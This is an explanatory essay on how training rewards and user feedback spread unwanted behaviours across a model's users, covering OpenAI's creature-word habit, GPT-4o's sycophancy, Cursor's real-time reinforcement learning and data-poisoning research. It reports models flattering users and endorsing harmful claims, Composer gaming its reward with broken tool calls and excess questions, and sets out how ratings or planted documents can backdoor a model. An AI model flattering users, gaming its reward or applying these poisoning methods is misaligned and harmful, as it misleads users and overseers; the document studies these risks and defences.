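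OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, its next model, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", but it gives no count. Further investigation found the same overuse of "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The search confirms that the data contained examples that could feed the loop. It does not show how many came from models trained on the Nerdy reward, or how GPT-5.5 would have turned out without them.

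GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it learned the habit too. It mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. Withdrawing the prompt could not help much by then, because the habit was already in the weights. The account does not separate the effect of the fine-tuning examples from that of the reward, which may still have been in use when GPT-5.5's training began.

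OpenAI had rewarded a style it wanted for one group of users, and part of that style reached everyone in the next releases. All of this learning took place between releases. OpenAI's account does not describe any model that changed while people were talking to it, or suggest that users who selected Nerdy trained the model for others by doing so.

### The repairs and the outside evidence

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. Much of that fall required no change to the model's weights. With the made-up rates above, moving every Nerdy user to an ordinary prompt would cut mentions by about two-thirds. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words. Because it made both changes, nobody could tell from a later model without the habit which one had worked. The account also gives no rates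 for a model trained after these changes.

OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex never to talk about goblins, pigeons and the other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The public learned of the instruction when OpenAI posted Codex's code, and Gizmodo noticed that it appeared twice. According to Mother Jones, Wired reported the instruction on a Tuesday and OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

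An instruction of this kind works against a learned habit without removing it. In a simple test, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, with no system prompt, to accept every harmful request. Adding a system prompt telling it to refuse them lowered its acceptance rate from 100 to 26.2 percent, but the same model had accepted none before that training. An instruction in Codex's prompt would also have no effect for people using ChatGPT. On 5 May, TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) listed eight goblin phrases from one long conversation about a presentation, including "the little formatting goblins". That is one person's experience, and a model that has used a phrase once is likely to repeat it in the same conversation.

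Some evidence for the habit came from outside the company before it published its explanation. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena, a website where people compare models, as saying that the creature words were visible in its traffic, where no instruction suppressed them. The essay's own tests found very little. Asked ten times to name a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 always answered "giraffe", and an open question about fantasy and adventure produced at most one goblin in ten answers from any of the five models tested. These tests could easily have missed the habit, although the essay took their results as evidence against a training artefact. A one-word answer leaves no room for a metaphor, and a habit present in 1 percent of answers would be absent from all ten about 90 percent of the time.

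Arena's traffic supports the claim that the habit existed and grew. The claim that the Nerdy reward caused it depends on OpenAI's internal data, which outsiders cannot examine. The company's separate findings fit together well, and no rival explanation accounts for the concentration in one personality, the bias in that personality's reward and the parallel growth elsewhere. However, the strongest evidence of provenance would come from retraining without the reward, and OpenAI does not report having done this.

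### Training under a prompt that asks for the trait

Inoculation prompting, by contrast, tries to keep an unwanted behaviour from spreading by asking for it in the training prompt. Two groups published the method in October 2025 under the same main title. Tan and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* describes training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Trained on these alone, the model learned to do both. When every training example also had the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the prompt was removed, though it still often used capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Ordinary training produced a model that used Spanish about 60 percent of the time, but when the prompt was added to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

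Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the training data less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model as a whole. A simple case shows the size of the effect. Let *p* be the probability that the model already gives to the trained behaviour, and *z* its log-odds. Training lowers −log *p*, and the slope of that loss with respect to *z* is:

−(1 − *p*)

If the prompt already makes Spanish 95 percent likely, the first training step pushes the model toward Spanish with a strength of 0.05. Without the prompt, Spanish might be 1 percent likely, and the push would be 0.99, about twenty times as strong. An experiment supports this explanation. The researchers first taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. Prompts that relied on the association worked as inoculation only after the model had learned it.

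Wichers and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* tested four other unwanted behaviours: cheating on coding tests, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreeing with wrong answers, and writing toxic replies. Prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training generally suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, some prompts reduced cheating after training even though none had made the untrained model cheat, so drawing out the behaviour doesn't fully explain the effect. Wording also had effects that would be hard to predict. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's tendency to agree with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts asking for harmful advice often failed to elicit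 it, possibly because the untrained model refused.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in the reinforcement learning of its production models. According to *Conditional misalignment*, the company found that it substantially reduced the wider misbehaviour that can follow when a model learns to cheat. To approximate reinforcement learning, the paper trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers that the model itself had written under an inoculation prompt. When that exact prompt was restored, 11.6 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's answers. Prompts with similar wording or the opposite meaning no longer triggered any misalignment. But training on a model's own answers did not help Qwen3-32B in a related test.

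Zhao and colleagues compared inoculation with another remedy in their programming experiment. For the inoculated version, the training prompt described the flaw in the grader and permitted the model to use it. The other remedy was the penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour when there is no system prompt. These are the percentages of answers that exploited the flaw:

| Prompt in the test | Ordinary training | Inoculation | Penalty |
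|---|---|---|---|
| Expert programmer | 49.8 | 42.7 | 0.2 |
| No system prompt | 41.8 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| Helpful assistant | 54.7 | 45.1 | 0.0 |
| Cheating forbidden | 53.6 | 39.1 | 0.0 |

The inoculated results had standard deviations of 10 to 17 points, so most of the apparent improvements are uncertain. Inoculation also lost most of the accuracy gained through ordinary training, while the penalty largely preserved it. But the penalty removed the exploit under the training prompt too. That is desirable when the behaviour is cheating, but a developer training a personality wants the model to keep the style when given that personality's prompt.

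### When a prompt confines what a model learns

The part of the Nerdy prompt that OpenAI published called for playfulness but not for goblins. If inoculation works by making the training data less surprising, the prompt would have made the playful tone less surprising but not the creatures, so the model would still have learned those as something new. That could explain why the words spread. Tan and colleagues found a similar limit when they tried to contain the effects of training on insecure code. A prompt that described the flawed code worked, but a closely matched one that left out the flaws did not.

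The experiments by Zhao and colleagues complicate this explanation. They trained small models on example answers containing "goblin", using the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, which does not mention goblins. The habit appeared mostly under that prompt, at a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under others. With the same prompt, the gap was smaller for other behaviours, at 26.0 points for agreeing with wrong answers and 18.5 for cheating on coding tests. A prompt can therefore confine a habit it does not mention, but how well it does so varies by habit.

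This result is closer to OpenAI's than it first appears. With the three prompts that confined the habit well, goblins were about 160 times as common under the training prompt as elsewhere, compared with 78 times in ChatGPT. But ChatGPT had enough traffic for people to notice the goblins that appeared elsewhere.

Training history could account for some of the difference. Before teaching the goblin habit, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to respond to ordinary web text under the Nerdy-like prompt as it would with no system prompt. This made the model's internal states under the two conditions more similar. The gap for goblins then fell from 61.9 to 51.3 points, and the gap for cheating disappeared. OpenAI's models go through many rounds of training, and any round that makes a personality's responses more like the default ones could narrow the gap in the same way.

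In another experiment, the researchers replaced some of a trained model's internal activations with those from before training. In models whose goblin habit stayed with its prompt, replacing the activations at the system prompt greatly reduced the habit. In the model trained as a "helpful assistant", whose habit spread widely, the important activations were at the marker that opens every answer, which is the same whatever the system prompt.

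Inoculation would have been difficult to use against the goblins in any case. Wichers and colleagues point out that developers must know about an unwanted behaviour before training to write a prompt that asks for it, and OpenAI did not know that it was rewarding mentions of creatures. The penalty that Zhao and colleagues used does not require this knowledge, because it discourages any change in the model's default behaviour, including changes that nobody has thought to look for.

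## Products that retrain on their users' reactions

OpenAI designed the reward that spread goblins through ChatGPT. Companies can also build a reward from what users do, such as pressing a thumbs-up button or deleting code a model wrote. OpenAI did this for a ChatGPT update in April 2025, which it withdrew within days. The code editor Cursor has also done it, with new checkpoints as often as every five hours.

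### Thumbs-up ratings and a flattering ChatGPT

In April 2025, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, it tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them in one model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked it. The weight given to each signal shaped the model's behaviour.

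The update of 25 April added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also changed memory and included fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily.

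Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the rating signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings carry a share *w* of the total weight, the frank answer leads by:

0.3(1 − *w*) − 0.5*w* = 0.3 − 0.8*w*

The frank answer loses its lead when *w* reaches 0.375. Two changes that each moved 20 percent of the weight to signals like this one would look harmless if tested separately, because the frank answer would still score higher. Together they would raise *w* to 0.4, and the flattering answer would score higher. These numbers are made up, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

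*The User Is Always… a Genius!* collects some of the results. One user claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster from a runaway trolley, and ChatGPT approved. Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

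Users who had never rated anything could still get sycophantic answers from GPT‑4o, because ratings had changed the weights that all users shared. In its first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and conceded that one default personality could not suit them all. It also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A rating usually records how someone felt when they read an answer, before they acted on it.

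### What the tests missed

Before release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of users given the new model with those of users who had the old one. Its measures included thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The test therefore partly measured whether the model got the thumbs-ups it had been trained to earn, and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those it required for release tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, not the well-meaning people GPT-4o flattered. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

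The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the flattery, but it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because it reversed all the update's changes at once. OpenAI does not report retraining the model without the rating signal. It noted that a user's own stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

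OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would test for sycophancy before releases, consider an early trial phase for volunteers, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let users choose among several default personalities. ChatGPT later offered several personalities, including Nerdy, but a test for sycophancy would not have caught Nerdy's references to goblins.

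### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's model, Composer, writes and edits code at a programmer's request. Such models learn mainly in simulated programming environments, but a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on real user sessions, as it had already done with Tab, its autocomplete model.

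Each cycle starts with Cursor's editor recording how users respond to the current checkpoint. The company collects billions of tokens from these sessions and turns the responses into rewards, which a training program uses to adjust all of the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through its test suites, including CursorBench, and releases it if the results show no significant decline. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could release up to about 34 checkpoints a week.

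Cursor's short retraining cycle keeps the training data close to the model's current behaviour. If the data came from a much older checkpoint, training would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still helped users. The signal is noisy even with fresh data, so Cursor needs large batches to make progress. A large batch dilutes any one programmer's contribution, but it dilutes a habit shared by all the staff of a big customer much less.

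Jackson and colleagues report that, in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 percent. They do not give the underlying rates, the number of users or the margins of error. If the changes are relative, the share of users who sent a dissatisfied message would have fallen from, say, 10 percent to about 9.7 percent. The first two measures also resemble the reactions that Cursor trains on, so the test has some of the weakness of OpenAI's. Users may also have been happier partly because responses came faster.

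### Two faults in the reward

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded training examples in which the call was invalid. The model then learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because they never brought a negative reward. To see why, suppose that a success scores +1, a failure scores −1, and the model succeeds with probability *p*. The expected score of a real attempt is:

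*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

A discarded example has no effect on training, so a broken call scores 0, which is higher than an attempt's expected score whenever *p* is below one half. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. In this illustration, a broken call would then score −1, so it could never score higher than an attempt's expected score.

The other fault affected editing. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Such questions help when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalised asking too many. Without a correction, the model would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function, though Jackson and colleagues do not explain how.

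Neither fault required a user to ask for anything unusual. The mistake was in Cursor's rules for turning users' reactions into numbers. To trace such a behaviour to its source, a company would need a record of its scoring rules and when they changed, as well as a log of users' sessions.

### What Cursor has said since

Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* is a later interview with Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies some of the training infrastructure. Cassano said Cursor was still updating the model every few hours from users' reactions. He said the company was trying to shorten this cycle but would eventually have to lengthen it, because users take longer to respond when an agent works on longer tasks. He described the signals only as signs that a user was "happy or sad" with the model's work and would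 not discuss the details of the reward.

In the interview, Dzhulgakov and Cassano also explained why live use cannot replace simulation. Dzhulgakov pointed out that a model can try the same task 16 or 128 times in a simulation, which shows more precisely what works, while a real user's request produces only one attempt. A bad attempt also spoils a real user's work, whereas in a simulation it only wastes some computing time. Cassano added that a model must already be good before training on live use can start, because people would not use a poor one or give feedback on it. The main reinforcement learning for Composer 2 therefore took place in a close imitation of the Cursor environment, as Rush describes in *A technical report on Composer 2*.

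Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which announced a new version in May 2026, does not mention real-time reinforcement learning. It describes a targeted form of context distillation, in which the teacher is given a short hint at the point where the model made a mistake. For example, if the model tried to use a tool that does not exist, the hint lists the available tools. Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one of them, the model was supposed to rebuild a feature, but it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Automated monitoring helped Cursor find such shortcuts.

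By then, Cursor was also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that SpaceX had bought Anysphere, which makes Cursor. *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the joint model was due as early as 8 July.

### Harms that users do not notice

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model learning from live use has more opportunities to exploit its reward, but they argue that it is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to finish are "less forgiving", so each attempt to exploit the reward becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that scores higher must be better.

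This is plausible for faults that get in a user's way. A programmer whose assistant keeps producing broken commands will complain or stop using it, and Cursor can respond within hours. Cassano offers some further support. He says models sometimes detect a simulated environment and try tricks there to earn more reward, so real use may reveal behaviour that a simulation does not.

The argument is weaker when users like the fault. GPT-4o's flattery pleased the people in OpenAI's A/B test, so their reactions made the problem look like an improvement. Even in Cursor's own examples, it is unclear whether users found the faults. Jackson and colleagues say that monitoring caught the drop in edits, and they do not say how the broken tool calls were found.

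Users may also be unable to see the harm. Suppose Composer can write a feature with or without a check on who may open a file, and the check sometimes blocks the programmer during testing, so users keep the version with it 90 percent of the time and the version without it 92 percent. A reward for edits that persist would favour the insecure code. Cursor usually receives a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. If someone discovered the flaw three months later, the company could have released more than 400 checkpoints by then, and the people whose files were exposed might never have used Cursor.

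The harm may also fall on a minority of customers. Jackson and colleagues do not report measuring how one customer's sessions change another's results. If 95 percent of users kept 3 percent more edits and the other 5 percent kept 11.4 percent fewer, the average would still rise by 2.28 percent, assuming both groups started at the same rate. Cursor could test for this by training with and without a large customer's sessions and comparing the results on other customers' tasks.

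Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, whose coding patterns may differ from general ones. These versions might also keep one customer's habits out of another's model, but the company presents them as a way to specialise Composer. Jackson and colleagues report no test against hostile users, although such users could fake their reactions to steer the training.

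### Testing a model that changes several times a day

Cursor tests each new checkpoint in case it is worse than the previous one. A slow decline could pass every such test. Suppose a suite has 1,000 problems and the model solves 95 percent of them. The standard error of that score is:

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points

If the errors in two checkpoints' scores are independent, the scores must differ by about 1.9 points before the difference can be distinguished from chance. A decline of 0.1 points per checkpoint would go unnoticed each time, but at 34 checkpoints a week it would add up to 3.4 points. Also comparing each new checkpoint with a fixed older one would reveal the trend. A stricter test would reject more sound checkpoints, and even a 5 percent chance of rejecting each one would block one or two a week.

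The same problem affects safety evaluations by outsiders, such as government institutes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that an evaluation describes only the model evaluators tested. Its example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which refuses to write malware when evaluators test it and then learns from users' reactions. Some security professionals with a legitimate need object to its refusals. If training rewards whatever satisfies them, CodeBot gradually refuses less often, and after six months the evaluation no longer describes it, even though nobody has attacked it.

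Composer resembles CodeBot, but Cursor updates it in separate checkpoints and can test each one before release. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether those tests cover refusals or the security of the code. At Cursor's fastest pace, a model tested in a three-week outside evaluation would be about 100 checkpoints old by the end.

The Oxford initiative suggests requiring a new evaluation once a model has changed by more than a set amount from its tested state. It also proposes detailed logs of what each update taught the model, and continuous certification in place of a single approval. It concedes that none of these ideas is fully developed. A model that learns from frequent tests may also learn to pass them without becoming safer.

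In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues propose evaluating how a system's behaviour changes over time. Before release, evaluators would put copies of the system through long series of interactions, some scripted and some with simulated users. At regular intervals they would switch off learning, test what the system can do and tends to do, and chart the changes. They would also use these records to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed system will change, so that the developer could pause or reverse the learning in time.

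For Composer, such a trial might begin with a copy of the current checkpoint and simulated users who object to every refusal. Evaluators could run Cursor's usual update process and measure refusals after every tenth checkpoint. But the simulated users would need to be convincing, and Cursor says it trains on real users because they are difficult to simulate.

Pacchiardi and colleagues point out two other obstacles. Tiny differences in early experience might grow until prediction becomes impossible, as they do in weather forecasting. A system might also settle into one of several stable patterns of behaviour, and a trial that reached only harmless ones would not rule out harmful ones. A single example can prove that either problem exists, but ruling it out would require knowing every state the system could reach. Pacchiardi and colleagues are arguing for a research programme and have not built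 such a trial.

They are mainly concerned with systems that adapt continuously, often separately for each user, which makes testing every step infeasible. They exclude new versions that a provider releases, so Composer is a borderline case. It may be an easier case, because all its users share one sequence of checkpoints, and Cursor could keep every checkpoint and retest it when someone discovers a new kind of fault.

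Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act will require some developers to deal with feedback of this kind. It applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. A hiring system, for example, might learn from recruiters' choices among candidates it had ranked. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed it. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery and lifts. Annex III includes uses in employment, education and credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes, but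 not ordinary use of a chat assistant or a code editor. Article 15(4) also does not mention one customer's influence on another, so it would apply to cross-user contamination only where biased outputs feed back into the system.

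## How one user's ratings can change a model for all users

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on user ratings in the update it withdrew in April 2025, and those users presumably rated honestly. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) at MIT and IBM Research studied what a dishonest user could do with the same kind of ratings. They published their experiments in July 2025 and have since revised and extended them. A few hundred ratings made a small model more likely to accept invented facts and false financial news, and to write insecure code, when answering ordinary questions.

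### What the attacker controls

The attacker has only an ordinary chat window. They choose a prompt *x*, the model writes an answer *y*, and they give it a rating *f*, which is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The developer later trains the model on many users' prompts, answers and ratings. The model writes every answer here, whereas in most earlier research on poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in training data, the attacker could write the answers as well as the prompts.

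A user who cannot write a model's answers can still get it to repeat a false statement, because models often repeat what a prompt contains. If the user gives that answer a thumbs-up, the developer's records then contain the false statement as the model's own answer, marked as a good one. Developers had reasons to think such feedback was safe. Many other people rate answers too, which should make any one person's influence tiny. Researchers had mostly found that preference tuning changes a model's tone or its readiness to refuse, but not its factual knowledge. It also seemed that users could not teach a model anything new without writing its answers.

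### Why an undecided model moves most

In most of the experiments, the researchers trained the model with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a form of preference tuning that learns from single rated answers. Its loss for one answer is:

1 − σ(*f* β [*r* − *z*₀]), where *r* = log [π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)]

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed copy of it from before training, so *r* measures how much more likely training has made the answer. *z*₀ is the KL divergence between the two models' answers, β is a constant that sets how closely the model follows the ratings, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when an answer with a thumbs-up becomes more likely or an answer with a thumbs-down becomes less likely.

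How far a rating moves the model depends on how likely the answer already was. Suppose a prompt leaves the model with two possible answers, a false one with probability *p* and a true one with probability 1 − *p*. A thumbs-up on the false answer pushes up its log-odds with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*, as in the earlier example of inoculation prompting. But the attacker can give that thumbs-up only when the model writes the false answer, which happens in a share *p* of attempts. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to:

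*p*(1 − *p*)

The average push is largest when *p* is 0.5, where it equals 0.25. If the model writes the false answer only 1 percent of the time, the attacker rarely has anything to reward, and the average push is about 0.01. The push is equally small if the prompt instructs the model to give the false answer and it does so 99 percent of the time. Such an instruction works like an inoculation prompt. Giving the true answer a thumbs-down whenever it appears doubles the push, to a maximum of 0.5.

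Hilel and colleagues therefore used prompts meant to make the two answers about equally likely. Zephyr-7B, their main model, produced the false answer in 68 percent of samples. Qwen 2.5-7B, which they used as a check, did so in about 47 percent.

The change carries over to ordinary questions because the model uses the same weights to answer them. An attacker's prompt about an invented animal shares its subject and much of its wording with a plain question about that animal, and nothing in the training data limits the rewarded answer to the attacker's prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that habits spread from one system prompt to others because the training data similarly lacked contrast between them. The effect was stronger when the attacker's prompt also contained the plain question, which made the two more alike.

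### What the ratings taught the model

The standard training set had 2,000 examples. Of these, 200 (10 percent) were poisoned, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers that stood in for honest users' ratings. After training, the researchers asked the model about each target without the attacker's instructions. In the multiple-choice tests, they gave it a true and a false statement and counted how often it assigned the false one a higher probability.

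To find an upper bound on the attack's effect, the researchers let the attacker write the training answers directly. The model then preferred false claims about two invented animals in 97 percent of multiple-choice questions. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 percent. Preference tuning can evidently teach facts as well as style, but a user who can only chat with the model cannot write its training answers.

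An attacker who could only write prompts and rate answers achieved less. These are the percentages of tests in which the model chose or wrote what the attacker wanted:

| Target | Multiple choice before | Multiple choice after | Open questions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 5 | 51 | No clear effect |
| Invented animal, plain question added to the prompt | 5 | 65 | No clear effect |
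| False financial news | 34 | 80.7 | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 0–3 | 53 | 60 |

Choosing between two statements is a lenient test because guessing would score 50 percent. With a score of 51 percent, the model no longer rejected the invented animal but did not reliably accept it. When asked open questions about the animals or the news, it still gave its earlier answers, even after training on 5,000 examples, 40 percent of them poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16 percent of the open answers contained what the attacker had planted.

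Insecure code was the exception. The attacker rewarded programs that connect to a cryptocurrency exchange without checking the server's certificate, which lets a third party intercept the traffic. After training, the model wrote this flaw into 60 percent of its solutions to open-ended coding tasks. Hilel and colleagues suggest that training only had to shift the model between two behaviours it already had, whereas the invented animal contradicted its existing knowledge. This result is also the most worrying, because the program runs with or without the check and its user may never look at the setting. The size of the training set behind the 53 percent in the table is uncertain, however, because the paper's first version gives 5,000 examples with 40 percent poisoned, while the revision gives 2,000 with 10 percent.

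The researchers repeated the test on invented facts with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. They report a rate of 11 percent in multiple choice, relative to the untrained model, and 5 percent in open answers. They call this comparable to KTO, but both rates are far below 51 or 65 percent. The attack works with more than one training method, but its strength clearly depends on which one is used.

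*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between the answers models prefer and the answers they write. DPO with 10 percent poisoned pairs taught two small models to prefer answers with a negative stance towards AI, but this preference only partly carried over to what they wrote for new prompts. This is possibly because DPO raises an answer's probability relative to the rejected answer, which may still leave it unlikely. The attacker in those experiments supplied the training data, so a user who could only rate answers would probably have had less effect.

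No one has shown the attack on a live product. Hilel and colleagues used open models with about seven billion weights, while commercial systems are larger and may have safeguards that outsiders cannot examine. Their honest feedback was also unusual in that further training on it should hardly change the model. They chose UltraFeedback, which Zephyr had already trained on, for this reason.

### One attacker among many honest users

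An attacker could not realistically supply 10 percent of the ratings in a product with millions of users. The threat to such a product therefore depends on whether an attack requires a certain share of poisoned examples or only a certain number.

Hilel and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately for the false financial news, with 240 training runs for each combination. With 2,000 clean examples, adding 1,000 poisoned ones raised the model's preference for the false news from about 27 to 85 percent. With 10,000 clean examples, adding 1,000 poisoned ones raised it from about 32 to 73 percent. The poisoned share fell from a third to an eleventh, but the gain fell only from 58 to 41 points. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, although honest feedback did weaken the attack.

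It is unclear how strong the effect is when the share of poisoned examples is smallest. The revised paper gives 73 percent for one poisoned example to a hundred clean ones, but the first version gives that figure for 1,000 poisoned examples among 10,000, a ratio of one to ten. The revision also reports that 100 poisoned examples were enough for a statistically significant effect, but it doesn't give the number of clean examples used with them.

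In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence that the number matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed in documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. A hundred such documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

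Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They also saw this in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

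These attackers wrote the training text themselves, which a user who rates answers cannot do. They also used a trigger phrase that ordinary text is unlikely to contain, so training on clean examples does little to remove the model's response to it. A false claim about the S&P 500 share index lacks this protection, because honest users ask about the index and can give a wrong answer a thumbs-down.

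Honest feedback should therefore protect common subjects better than rare ones. As with the earlier average over many customers, a person's influence depends on their share of the feedback on a subject. Someone who gives one rating in a million overall can still give nearly all the ratings on an obscure medicine or programming library. Hilel and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. They suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while feedback on unrelated subjects pushes it in other directions and so cancels little of the poisoned examples' effect. They did not test honest feedback that contradicted the false claims.

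Honest approval may also be scarce. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined two collections of real conversations and found that later messages often contained negative feedback, while positive feedback was rare. If the same is true of rating buttons, a few hundred false thumbs-ups would have more influence than the size of the user base suggests. But people may press a button more readily than they type praise.

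### Whether later training removes the change

Hilel and colleagues call the changes persistent, but they measured these changes directly after preference tuning. A company would keep training its model, and later rounds might overwrite what the model had learned from the attacker.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, USENIX Security 2025) studied this in networks that learn one task after another. Nearly all the tests used small image classifiers. One used BERT, a language model, but only to sort newsgroup posts by topic, so none of the networks generated text. The researchers planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. In one example, a small patch on a picture of a dog made the classifier label it a cat. Three established attacks worked at first but failed after the network had learned two or three more tasks,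 because the new training changed the weights they depended on.

Guo and colleagues then designed backdoors that lasted, using neurons that hardly change as a network learns. Over four later tasks, the weights of stable neurons that were important to the first task shifted by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for neurons chosen at random. Backdoors in the important neurons worked about 90 percent of the time in the image classifiers. In BERT, they worked 93.4 percent of the time on average over ten tasks, and 85 percent of the time in the last one.

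To place a backdoor this way, an attacker must tamper with the training code or control the training for one task. A user who rates answers can do neither, so a change caused by their ratings is more likely to fade like an ordinary backdoor. But it may fade more slowly than in the image classifiers, because each new task the classifiers learned involved different categories or rearranged images, while successive rounds of feedback on a chat assistant overlap considerably.

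In experiments on generative models, further training has removed backdoors more slowly or incompletely. Souly and colleagues taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), preference tuning on 10,000 examples of mathematical reasoning weakened a planted behaviour in a small Qwen model, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time. The tuning also lowered the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks.

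*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that techniques for preventing catastrophic forgetting inadvertently help backdoors survive, because they preserve harmful behaviour along with useful behaviour. In all these experiments on generative models, the attacker could alter the training data or the weights, so it is still unknown how long a change made through ratings alone would last.

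The ratings can also outlast the weights they changed. A developer may start each new version from an older base model and train it on all the feedback collected so far. Each version then learns the false claim again until someone deletes the ratings that reinforced it.

### Filtering and weighting feedback

The simplest defence is to limit how many ratings each account can contribute. If an attack needs 200 rated answers and each account may supply ten per training round, the attacker needs 20 accounts. Getting them is harder if each account requires a payment or a verified phone number than if accounts are free. The limit must also apply across rounds, because at Cursor's fastest pace of about 34 checkpoints a week, an account with ten ratings per round could supply about 340 in a week. Differential privacy can turn such a limit into a formal guarantee.

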